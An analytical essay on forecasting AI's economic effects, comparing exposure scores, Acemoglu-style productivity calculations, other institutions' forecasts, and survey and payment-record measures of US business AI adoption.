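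Newer exposure scores look much better at first sight. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated an average score for each of 141 countries by weighting the International Labour Organization's exposure score for each type of job by the share of the country's workers who do it. Scores range from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry. They compared these scores with usage data from three AI companies. Exposure alone explains 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates of national adoption, 77% in use of Anthropic's Claude per person and 81% in countries' rank in ChatGPT use. An exposure score 0.10 higher is associated with about twelve times as much use of Claude.

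However, rich countries with many office workers score high on exposure and also use more AI. The white-collar share of employment alone explains 91% of the variation in exposure, and national income alone explains 77%. When Murugan and colleagues include both in the model, adding exposure improves the fit by 0.1 percentage points for ChatGPT and not measurably for the other two. White-collar share and income must therefore explain at least about 61 to 81% of the variation in adoption without task ratings.

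Tasks may still matter, since office work could be why people in these countries find AI useful. But the data can't separate that explanation from better internet access or more money to spend on software, and a forecaster could rank countries about equally well without rating any tasks. The usage data also come from 2025 and early 2026, about when the ILO researchers produced their scores, so the fit doesn't show that the scores predicted usage in advance.

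Exposure scores do less well at predicting how AI use differs between women and men. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data, mainly because more of them do white-collar and sales work. But Murugan and colleagues cite research finding that women are less likely than men to use AI at work. A forecast based on exposure alone would therefore get the direction of this gap wrong in most of the world.

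### Which jobs change

Studies of whether AI exposure predicts changes in employment disagree, partly because they test different things. One of the strongest results showing a link, described by Lund and colleagues, comes from a 2025 study by Dominski and Lee. They scored occupations' exposure to AI at five stages of capability, from narrow machine learning to agents, and linked the scores to the US government's monthly household survey. They then compared the months around the start of 2023 with the same months two years later. An extra 10 points of exposure went with employment falling by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, hours at the main job by 0.31, and the share of people working full-time by 0.93 points.

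The employment effect is surprisingly large. If it were constant across the exposure scale, two occupations 30 points apart would diverge by 17 to 26 points in two years, while Coelli and Borland's high-risk and other occupations diverged by 3.5 points in five years. AI improved a great deal between the two periods, so a larger effect is plausible. But technology companies, which employ many people in highly exposed occupations, were also cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and a comparison between occupations can easily attribute some of those cuts to AI.

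AI may affect young workers' employment first. Using private payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated November 2025). Murugan and colleagues cite this paper and Lee Tucker's 2026 study of early-career hiring in US government data as evidence that exposure scores predict employment losses. Payroll records are more detailed and timely than household surveys, but Lee (2026) warns in *Position* that companies collect them for business purposes and that the records may not represent the whole workforce.

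By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours. They used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, then measured the effect of actual adoption. Their study is therefore a better test of how AI affects the people who use it, but it doesn't test whether highly exposed occupations shrink compared with others.

The Danish and American results could therefore both be right. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, people who already have jobs may see no change in pay or hours while young applicants find fewer openings. A study of existing workers would miss this, and an average across all ages could hide it. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets, so AI could affect hiring differently in each. On current evidence, exposure scores are a reasonable guide to where early effects on hiring might appear, but they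 are a poor basis for predicting how many jobs an occupation will lose.

In Broady and colleagues' results for AI, as opposed to automation in general, employment rose by about 4% between 2019 and 2024 in the 38 occupations where Copilot is most applicable and fell by about 1% in the 35 where it is least applicable. This is weak evidence against job losses from AI, because ChatGPT only came out in late 2022 and much of the period came before generative AI could have had any effect. In 2024 employment slipped slightly in the first group and rose by 2.4% in the second, but one year of data from a selected group of jobs can't establish a trend in either direction.

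Relying on a single score adds another source of error. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues compared a decade of exposure measures and found that they correlate weakly, sometimes negatively, with each other. No single score predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well, while a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained. This is the best evidence here that exposure scores contain information that simpler statistics don't. But the weights favour the most informative scores, and a combination that fits past unemployment well may not predict the next few years.

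Jobs can also change in ways that employment counts don't show. The OECD found that workers' average time with their employer, adjusted for age, fell more in riskier occupations. Over seven years, the drop was about one month larger for every 10 additional points of risk, and this difference was greater among older workers.

### When jobs change, and what a forecast would have to state

None of these results shows that exposure scores can predict timing. The best historical case for task-based reasoning is a forecast that gave no date. As Osborne and Frey recount, the economist Herbert Simon argued in 1960 that computers would take over routine work, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a similar conclusion from case studies. More than forty years later, economists at MIT showed that jobs heavy in routine tasks had declined since 1980. Simon was right about which jobs would shrink,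 but anyone who expected the decline within a decade would have been badly wrong.

Frey and Osborne's rough timeline included a pause after the high-probability occupations, because most of their probabilities were close to either 0 or 100%. Coelli and Borland point out that this pattern probably comes from the statistical model, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes, and from the experts having labelled about half of the 70 occupations automatable. The pattern is not evidence about the order in which engineers will solve problems.

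The defence that the 47% was never a forecast is a fair reply to people who claimed that Frey and Osborne had predicted 47% unemployment, since the pair explicitly denied estimating actual job losses. It is weaker as a general defence, because Frey and Osborne gave a rough period, said which workers computers would probably replace first, and drew lessons about which skills workers should acquire. A reader who planned a career around that advice would have been using it as a forecast.

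If the 47% figure describes only what machines can do, employment data can't refute it, but researchers could test it by giving machines every task in an occupation and seeing whether they can do all of them. Osborne and Frey offer a small example of this kind of evidence. Their experts had labelled waiters non-automatable, but their algorithm classified the job as automatable, and they cite a restaurant chain without waiters as proof that the algorithm was right. One chain can show only that some restaurants can operate without waiters, not that machines could do waiters' work in general, let alone that restaurants will stop hiring them.

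As a forecast, Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate had only a vague time horizon and no measurable outcome. Their scores for individual occupations don't fix this, because a 90% score never meant a 90% chance that the occupation would disappear by some date. They wrote that nobody could judge whether an occupation was truly automatable until a machine had taken it over. By that standard, a job that still exists can't count against the forecast, because it may yet be automated, though a job that machines have taken over can count in its favour.

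A version that somebody could score might read: "We are 80% confident that Bureau of Labor Statistics data will show employment in the occupations we rate above 70% at least 20% lower in May 2033 than in May 2013." The forecasters would have to publish the list of occupations in advance and say how they would handle changes to it. Broady and colleagues, for example, started their comparison in 2019 after the government had changed its occupation codes. Forecasters using today's AI exposure scores could make the same kind of statement, with separate predictions for AI use, hiring, hours and pay, since these may change at different times or not at all.

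The old division of work into routine and non-routine could serve as a simple baseline for exposure forecasts to beat. Frey and Osborne's scores would not have beaten it for 2013 to 2018.

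## Adding task savings up to national productivity

Exposure scores show only which tasks AI could speed up. To forecast productivity for a whole country, economists also have to estimate how many of those tasks firms will find worth handing to AI and how much they will save on each. Most bottom-up forecasters then add up the savings with Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

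### Hulten's theorem

Under the theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the percentage saved times that activity's share of the economy. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so national productivity rises by about 0.2%.

This looks too simple, because cheaper bookkeeping also changes prices, and some bookkeepers will move to other work. But in a competitive economy, employers pay workers roughly what their last hour of work adds to output. A bookkeeper who moves to another job at similar pay adds about as much there as before, so a few such moves hardly change total output. An economist can ignore them and add up the direct savings:

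TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving on that task)

Nobody has measured the saving on every task, so forecasters work with averages. Acemoglu uses four:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating within the period × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs

Labour's share matters because firms also pay for buildings and equipment. If wages are half of a firm's costs, cutting its wage costs by 20% cuts its total costs by only 10%.

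### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu starts with Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings. Weighting occupations by their total wages, he finds that 20% of US work is exposed to AI, and he treats this as a share of GDP. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that firms would find 23% of exposed computer-vision tasks worth automating. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all exposed work and concludes that tasks worth automating make up 4.6% of GDP.

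He averages the savings from two studies. In an online experiment, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. At a customer service company, staff with an AI assistant worked 14% faster. The average is 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed industries, so the average saving in total costs is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, which is how much AI would raise US TFP after ten years, or 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points a year. The 2024 working paper gave 0.71%, which corresponds to a labour share of about 0.57. AI Frontiers still quoted the older figure in May 2026.

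GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. Acemoglu's 0.66% TFP gain becomes a 1.16% gain in GDP if the capital stock grows in line with output. The GDP gain could reach 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. He notes that the extra investment doesn't make people better off, because they have to consume less to fund it.

The table shows how the ten-year TFP gain changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

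| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 30% of exposed tasks worth automating, not 23% | 0.87% |
| Labour-cost saving of 36%, not 27% | 0.89% |
| 40% of GDP exposed, not 20% | 1.3% |
| Labour-cost saving of 80% | 2.0% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 2.9% |

Acemoglu tried the two smallest changes himself. He got the 30% by assuming that computer vision gets 10% cheaper each year, and the 36% by including a third study, in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster. The larger values are close to ones that other forecasters use.

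Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about several of them can produce a very large disagreement about the result. With 40% of GDP exposed, all of it worth automating and an 80% saving, the gain is 17%, or about 1.6 points a year. But the formula can't produce explosive growth. Even if AI did every task in the economy with no labour, the gain would be 53.5%, or about 4.4% a year for a decade. Hulten's theorem isn't valid for a change that large, but the limit shows that forecasters who expect 30% growth must be relying on something other than today's tasks getting cheaper.

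### Where other forecasters differ

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses Acemoglu's formula and the same 23%, but puts exposure at 40% of GDP. Both exposure estimates come from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the task AI could complete, and labelled the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. AI could do 50 to 90% of a task in the middle group. Acemoglu read the label 0.5 as 50% and counted only tasks above that level, so he left out the whole middle group. The Penn Wharton paper includes these tasks and counts them as 70% exposed.

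Penn Wharton's reading fits the original definitions better. If it is right, correcting this one input would double Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.3%, which is still a small effect.

The full formula also includes labour's share of costs. Multiplying by Acemoglu's value for that share reduces the 2.3% saving from Penn Wharton's other three inputs to about 1.2%, even if every firm adopts AI. Penn Wharton's forecast of 1.5% by 2035 is higher because its analysts expect AI to improve, raising the labour-cost saving from 25% to 40% over the coming decades and the affected share of GDP from just under 10% to around 15% over the next two decades.

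According to Cunningham's summary of their 2023 report, Goldman Sachs's economists judged AI capable of 13 of the 39 types of work activity they examined, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They concluded that AI could take over as much as a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%, and raise labour productivity by about 15% over ten years. When AI takes over a task completely, it also saves all of the labour on that task, rather than 27%.

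The OECD's 2024 estimate assumes a 30% saving per task, close to Acemoglu's. Its higher result, 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, must therefore come mostly from exposure, adoption and the way its economists add up industries. They include the effect of cheaper work in one industry lowering costs in the industries that buy from it, which raises the total. They also include the shift of workers and spending towards slower-growing industries, which lowers it. For example, if law firms get more productive but people don't buy much more legal advice, workers and spending move to industries such as care, which then count for more in the national average.

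In 2025 the OECD extended the method to all G7 countries. It projected 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries. The projected gains in several other members were up to 50% smaller, partly because the OECD assumed firms there would adopt AI more slowly.

The IMF's economists began their 2025 study of Europe with nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu: 19.9% exposure, 23% of it worth automating, and a 27% saving in labour costs. They also tried other estimates of which tasks AI could automate, and concluded that Europe's productivity would rise by about 1% over five years. In their preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains about 2%, more than four times as much as Romania, because more of its people work in finance and other office jobs. They also estimated that the gain would shrink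 by over 30% if European rules halved AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and industries those rules cover.

A study for the European Central Bank shows how much these forecasts depend on the task ratings. It used Acemoglu's framework but had GPT-4 produce new ratings for about 17,000 tasks. It forecast a euro-area productivity gain of 3.5% over ten years, or 2.9% after adjusting for how prepared each country is. Even the lower figure is more than four times Acemoglu's for the United States, although AI firms attract far less investment in Europe.

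### Savings from real conversations

Anthropic has tried to estimate time savings from everyday use instead of from experiments. For a study published in November 2025, its researchers took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had the model estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

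The researchers weighted these speedups by each task's share of the national wage bill and assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They also assumed the whole economy would adopt current models over ten years. On those assumptions, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to TFP growth.

The 80% leaves out time that people spend checking or fixing the work after a conversation ends, because Claude has no access to what happens then. The researchers tested Claude's judgment on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Its ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the true ranking, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable given that Claude saw only a title and a description. But the test covered one occupation, and it measured how well Claude estimates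 the length of tasks, not how well it estimates the time AI saves.

In January 2026, Anthropic lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 by multiplying the time saved on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded. For companies that connect their own software to Claude, the figure was 1.0. This correction counts failed attempts as saving no time, but it doesn't subtract the time people lose on them, so the true gain could be lower still.

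The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. The January study includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the sample, because estimates for rarer tasks are unreliable. In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) calculates that including the rarer tasks would raise the result to around 5 points a year, a far bigger change than the correction for failures.

Anthropic's first TFP figure is about 17 times Acemoglu's. Adhikari attributes almost the entire gap to speed. An hour's task takes about 45 minutes with AI in the experiments Acemoglu used, and six or seven minutes in the Claude data. This explanation seems incomplete, because Anthropic also leaves out the 23% factor, reasoning that people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worth using. Leaving it out multiplies the result by more than four, so all other differences, including speed, account for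 only another factor of about four.

Anthropic's reason for leaving it out holds for the conversations in the sample, but doesn't show that everyone else with the same task would find AI worth using. The researchers assume they would when they extend the savings to the whole economy. People also probably bring Claude the versions of a task that they expect it to do well.

### Where the timing comes from

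Hulten's theorem doesn't determine when the savings arrive. Acemoglu spreads his estimated savings over ten years. If firms took twenty years to make the same changes, the total would still be 0.66%, but the annual gain would halve. Anthropic's 1.8 points depend on the assumed period in the same way.

Forecasters have also applied Svanberg and colleagues' 23% to three different periods. Acemoglu treats it as the share that firms will automate within ten years, the IMF's economists treat it as the share within five years, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model starts from it to estimate the share that firms will eventually automate. Neither the study's cost data nor the theorem can show which period is right.

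Penn Wharton's analysts base their timing for AI adoption on four earlier technologies: the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone. They align each technology's record by years since its first major product, such as the IBM PC in 1981 or the iPhone in 2007, and derive a common curve. They then extend the curve to 35 years and assume that firms will have put AI to nearly all its profitable uses within about 15 years. On this curve, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032, before the boost falls below 0.1 by 2040.

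The four records measure different things. The computer and internet records give the share of workers who use the technology at work, while the cloud computing record gives the share of employees whose firms use it. For smartphones, the analysts count an industry as an adopter once 2% of its job advertisements mention them. The formula requires the share of suitable tasks that people actually do with the technology, which none of the four records measures.

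Early adoption of generative AI was also faster than the curve implies. About 26% of US workers used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, while 17% used the internet at work two years after Netscape's browser became widespread. If adoption stays ahead of the curve, the gains will come sooner than Penn Wharton projects.

In *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, Santaniello and Moroz (2026) describe the approach of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. They expect adoption to speed up late this decade and reach 80% of possible uses by 2040 in most advanced economies. They use an S-curve because adoption accelerates as firms test the technology and fit it into their work, then slows as fewer uses remain. They don't tie the 2040 date to any particular earlier technology. In their model, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade and 4.5% in the long run.

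Santaniello and Moroz also show how much the speed of adoption matters. In their main forecast, world GDP grows by 2.4% a year in the 2030s. Growth is nearly 3% if firms adopt AI faster, and about 2.2% if adoption is slower, levels off at a lower level and brings smaller benefits.

A 2026 model by Verschuere and Cameron, described in *ProMarket*, sets a separate limit for each industry on how much work AI can automate. They estimate that AI can eventually automate about 12% of construction, 68% of information, technology and finance, and 75% of customer service. They also separate four speeds: how fast AI becomes able to do tasks, how fast firms hand out the tools, how fast people reorganise their work around them, and how fast firms replace workers. They argue that reorganisation drives productivity and lags well behind the supply of tools.

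Their S-curve adds about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years and $2 trillion in the long run, or roughly 5% and 7% of an economy of about $30 trillion. Three-quarters of the gain therefore arrives within five years, which is hard to reconcile with the examples they cite, electricity and computers. Those took decades to affect productivity statistics because firms had to reorganise. They say the most exposed US industries are already 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, but other causes could explain part of that. They also disclose that they work for a trading firm that could profit if AI-related assets rise.

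The table compares these forecasts, converted to rough annual averages. They cover different places and use different measures of productivity, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Forecast | Source of the timing | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US TFP | Ten years, fixed | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, US TFP | Curve from four earlier technologies | 0.15 |
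| IMF, European productivity | Five years, fixed | 0.2 |
| Santaniello and Moroz, US productivity | S-curve reaching 80% of uses by 2040 | 0.35 |
| Verschuere and Cameron, US output | S-curve with a ceiling for each industry | 1 |
| Anthropic, US labour productivity | Universal adoption in ten years | 1.0–1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs, US labour productivity | Ten years, starting after widespread adoption | Just under 1.5 |

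### Large savings and weak links

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When AI makes some tasks much faster, the productivity gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a client needs both a legal brief and a court hearing, extra briefs can't replace the hearing. The hearing is a weak link, a task that stays slow and limits the gain from speeding up the other tasks.

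The table shows how much total output rises in a simplified economy that uses only labour. AI speeds up tasks that make up 20% of labour costs.

| Method | AI saves 27% of the time | AI saves 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs × time saved, as in Acemoglu's formula | 5.4% | 18% |
| Tasks can't replace each other (elasticity of 0) | 5.7% | 22% |
| Tasks replace each other poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 6.1% | 34% |
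| Tasks replace each other moderately well (elasticity of 1) | 6.5% | 58% |

The choice of elasticity greatly affects the result when savings are as large as those in Claude's estimates. It barely matters for savings as small as Acemoglu's, and a more exact calculation would raise his estimate slightly. Anthropic's 2025 estimate uses an elasticity of 1, which gives the highest results in the table. Acemoglu uses 0.5 elsewhere in his paper, based on another economist's estimate.

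Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that speeding up some tasks may not speed up the whole job. A teacher may plan lessons much faster with AI but still spend the same hours in the classroom. Their January 2026 report also includes an estimate that assumes the tasks within a job can't easily replace each other. According to Adhikari, adjusting for AI's failures and for tasks that hold back the rest of a job leaves an estimate of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

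Verschuere and Cameron account for weak links using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people must still do a fifth of a job, the whole job can get at most five times faster, however good AI is at the rest. They say their ceilings won't rise as AI improves, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or based on relationships. This seems too strong, since better robots could do some of the physical work and governments can change regulations.

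### Hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks that even his estimate of 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if success is simple to measure and depends on a few clear factors, as it does in keeping equipment records. Interviewing credit card applicants is hard because a good result depends on context and is difficult to verify. Using a statistical classifier, he estimates that about 73% of exposed work is easy. For the rest, he assumes a labour-cost saving of 7%, half of what the customer service study found. This lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

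The 7% is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the total. The gain would be about 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks and 0.66% if it saved as much on them as on easy ones. The distinction between easy and hard tasks would matter more if AI could do the many hard tasks that Acemoglu's exposure figure leaves out. AI Frontiers contrasts his view with that of the economist Anton Korinek, who treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to handle harder tasks as developers use more computing power.

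Anthropic's data partly supports Korinek's view. Claude sped up tasks about ninefold when the request took a high-school education to understand, and about twelvefold when it took a college education. Success rates fell only slightly, from 70% for requests below high-school level to 66% for college-level ones. But years of schooling aren't the same as Acemoglu's idea of difficulty, since a college-level calculation can have an answer that is easy to check. Users also choose what to ask, so the data may leave out hard tasks they expect Claude to fail.

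### New products and better models

The formula covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out new products, new kinds of jobs and faster scientific research, any of which could make the gain larger. The Penn Wharton Budget Model lists the same omissions among its limitations. Acemoglu excluded major scientific advances because he thought them unlikely to matter within ten years. His "no more than 0.66%" is therefore an upper limit only on the gain from doing existing work more cheaply.

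Acemoglu replies that some new activities would raise GDP while making people worse off. In a study of social media, users valued access to TikTok or Instagram at an average of $53 a month while others were using it, but would have paid $19 a month for everyone they knew, including themselves, to stop. He applies the ratio of $19 to $53 to activities worth 2% of GDP, roughly the size of online advertising and cybercrime. AI could then add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls this very speculative. It is a better argument against using GDP to measure welfare than against a high GDP forecast.

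He also gave reasons why his figure may be too high. Large companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, which is slow and expensive, and he cites research finding that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. The need to reorganise is still a serious objection, but the adoption figure is a weak one because it predates ChatGPT by three years.

The 27% figure is the most dated part of Acemoglu's estimate, because the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5 and the programming assistant in his alternative calculation ran on a version of GPT-3. Anthropic used much newer models but also assumed that AI would not improve for ten years, which its researchers consider unlikely. They suggest that 1.8 points could be close to a lower bound as models improve, though uneven adoption could keep the gain smaller at first. The Penn Wharton Budget Model allows for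 improvement, but its path from 25% to 40% is an assumption rather than a measured trend.

According to Adhikari, as of March 2026 nobody had run a large randomised trial of current models on the full range of tasks workers bring to them. Such a trial would show how much of the difference between 27% and 80% comes from better AI and how much from users choosing favourable tasks.

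## Surveys and payment data on AI use

Forecasters who add up task savings have to assume how many firms will use AI and by when. Surveys measure current adoption, but their estimates vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares, for the Federal Reserve, three US surveys that put adoption in late 2025 at 18%, 41% and 78%. It also cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

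### Why the surveys disagree

The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Each firm counts equally, regardless of size. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which economists ask individuals about their use of generative AI at work. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks executives whether their firm uses AI and weights each answer by the firm's number of employees. The result is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI, including workers who don't use it themselves.

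All three figures can be true of the same economy. The invented one below has 100 firms and 2,500 workers.

| Firm size | Firms | Workers per firm | Firms using AI | Workers at those firms | Workers who use AI themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 5 | 11 | 55 | 35 |
| Medium | 9 | 50 | 6 | 300 | 150 |
| Large | 1 | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | | 18 | 1,955 | 1,025 |

Here 18% of firms use AI, 41% of workers use it, and 78% of workers are at firms that use it. The large firm accounts for most of the gap between 18% and 78%. If it stopped using AI, the share of firms using AI would fall only to 17%, but the share of workers at those firms would fall to 14%.

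The real economy is similarly lopsided. According to Allen, 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, and they employ 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

Allen thinks the gaps are mainly due to differences in samples and in what the surveys count. But weighting by employment explains less in reality than in the invented economy, where the one large firm uses AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who include Census Bureau economists, reweighted the bureau's survey answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. This raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The rate couldn't rise much further because only around 30% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI in early 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

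Weighting explains 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures. The other 46 must come from the questions, the people answering them or the firms that choose to respond. The Census Bureau originally worded its question to pick up only significant uses of AI, and Allen suggests that firms which have answered it for a while may still read it that way. Executives may know more about their company than whoever fills in a government form. About 10 to 11% of Census respondents in late 2025 said they didn't know whether their business used AI. But executives may feel pressure to say that they are using AI to make the company more efficient, which would push up the Atlanta Fed's figure. Only around 10% of businesses responded to the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions that winter, and nobody knows whether AI users were more or less likely than others to reply.

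Comparing firms' answers with workers' answers suggests that the Census figure is too low as a measure of any use at all. The share of workers who use AI on the job shouldn't be larger than the share whose workplace uses it, yet the first is 41% and the second is 32%. The bureau also asked firms whether their workers use AI in their tasks, and firms that said yes employ 41% of workers. Both 41% figures could be right only if practically everybody at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. More likely, some firms don't know what their staff do, or don't think an employee's occasional use of a chatbot is worth reporting.

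The Atlanta Fed's 78% also covers all kinds of AI, while the workers' survey covers only generative AI. Executives at firms employing 54% of workers reported using large language models, and that figure is a better comparison with the workers' 41%. If both figures are right and few people use AI without their employer's involvement, about three-quarters of the workers at those firms use it themselves, which seems high but not impossible.

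Allen recommends the Census survey for measuring the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the population survey for the share of workers who use it. He treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work. A forecast that starts from 18% leaves far more room for growth in adoption than one that starts from 78%, though both figures are for the same country in the same two months.

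### Payment records

Payment records don't depend on how people interpret a survey question. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, checks receipts and bills from more than 85,000 American businesses for AI products. It counts a business as an adopter in any month the business pays for one. In September 2026, 55.9% were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, reports 56.8% for October.

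This is more than twice the Census Bureau's figure for about the same time. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American businesses, and when Ramp (2025) launched the index, it accepted that it was fair to suspect they were keener on AI than most. The table compares Ramp's figures with the Census Bureau's. The two sources define firm sizes differently, and the Census figures for industries are from spring 2026, when the national rate was about five points lower than in October.

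| Group | Ramp, September 2026 | Census Bureau, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 55.9% | 24.6% (early October) |
| Small businesses | 50.0% | 21–24% (under 50 employees, October) |
| Large businesses | 65.7% | 40.7% (250 or more employees, October) |
| Information | 79.9% | 39.7% (spring) |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% (spring) |
| Retail | 49.9% | About 14% (spring) |

Ramp's figures for AI use among small firms and among shops are at least twice as high as the Census Bureau's, so having too many large or technology companies in its sample isn't Ramp's only problem. A small shop that uses Ramp probably differs from other small shops in ways that also make it likelier to buy AI, and reweighting the sample by size and industry wouldn't correct for those differences.

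Ramp's index also misses the use of free tools and employees' personal accounts. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's data blog, adds that the index misses AI features built into other software. The true rate of AI use is therefore probably above 55.9% among Ramp's customers, but probably below that among all US businesses. The same post wrongly states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, an easy mistake to make because the index covers only Ramp's customers.

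The index is more useful for tracking change, since much of its bias should stay similar from month to month. Ramp wrote in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". At the pace of the year to September 2026, its own index would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%, even if growth didn't slow near the top.

### The Census series and its three questions

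The Census Bureau runs the longest-running frequent survey of AI use by US firms, but it has changed the question twice. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that when the bureau started asking in September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and the last survey with this wording found that 10% of businesses used AI.

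In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the rate jumped to 17.3%. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasons for changing the question. Some respondents didn't think of their business as a producer of goods or services, so they assumed the question wasn't for them. Others said no, then mentioned in interviews that they used AI for hiring or accounting.

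Very little of the seven-point jump can be real growth. Under the old question, adoption had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month, so a month or two would have added less than one point. By Allen's figures, the change of question raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A law firm that drafts documents with AI could reasonably have said yes to either question, but a factory that uses AI only in its sales office would have said no to the old one.

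The new question is better, but a Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp's Ara Kharazian that they opposed the change because it meant losing the ability to follow adoption from 2023 onwards. A forecaster who draws one line through both series will mistake the effect of the new wording for a burst of adoption.

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultant Kent Applied, lists every reading since November 2025. The table shows some of these readings and the earlier figures.

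| Two weeks ending | Wording | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI, producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Autumn 2025 | AI, producing goods or services | About 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | AI, any business function | 17.3% |
| 11 January 2026 | AI, any business function | 18.2% |
| 5 April 2026 | AI, any business function | 19.8% |
| 28 June 2026 | AI, any business function | 21.7% |
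| 4 October 2026 | AI, any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence", any business function | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence", any business function | 25.0% |

Between November 2025 and early October 2026, adoption rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 42%. It rose by more points than in the last year of the old series but grew more slowly in percentage terms.

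Adoption doesn't rise steadily with firm size. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% of firms with one to four. Allen points out that young firms, which are often small, tend to be active users.

The second change of wording followed an executive order on "Super Intelligence" that the White House issued in September 2026. Since 19 October, the bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The first reading was 0.4 points lower than the one before. This drop means little, because the rate had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 and then recovered. The bureau also replaced its examples. The old list included "machine learning" and "natural language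 processing", and the new one includes data analysis, marketing and customer service. The more familiar examples could have increased the share of businesses that said yes while the unfamiliar name reduced it, so the small overall change doesn't prove that the name had no effect.

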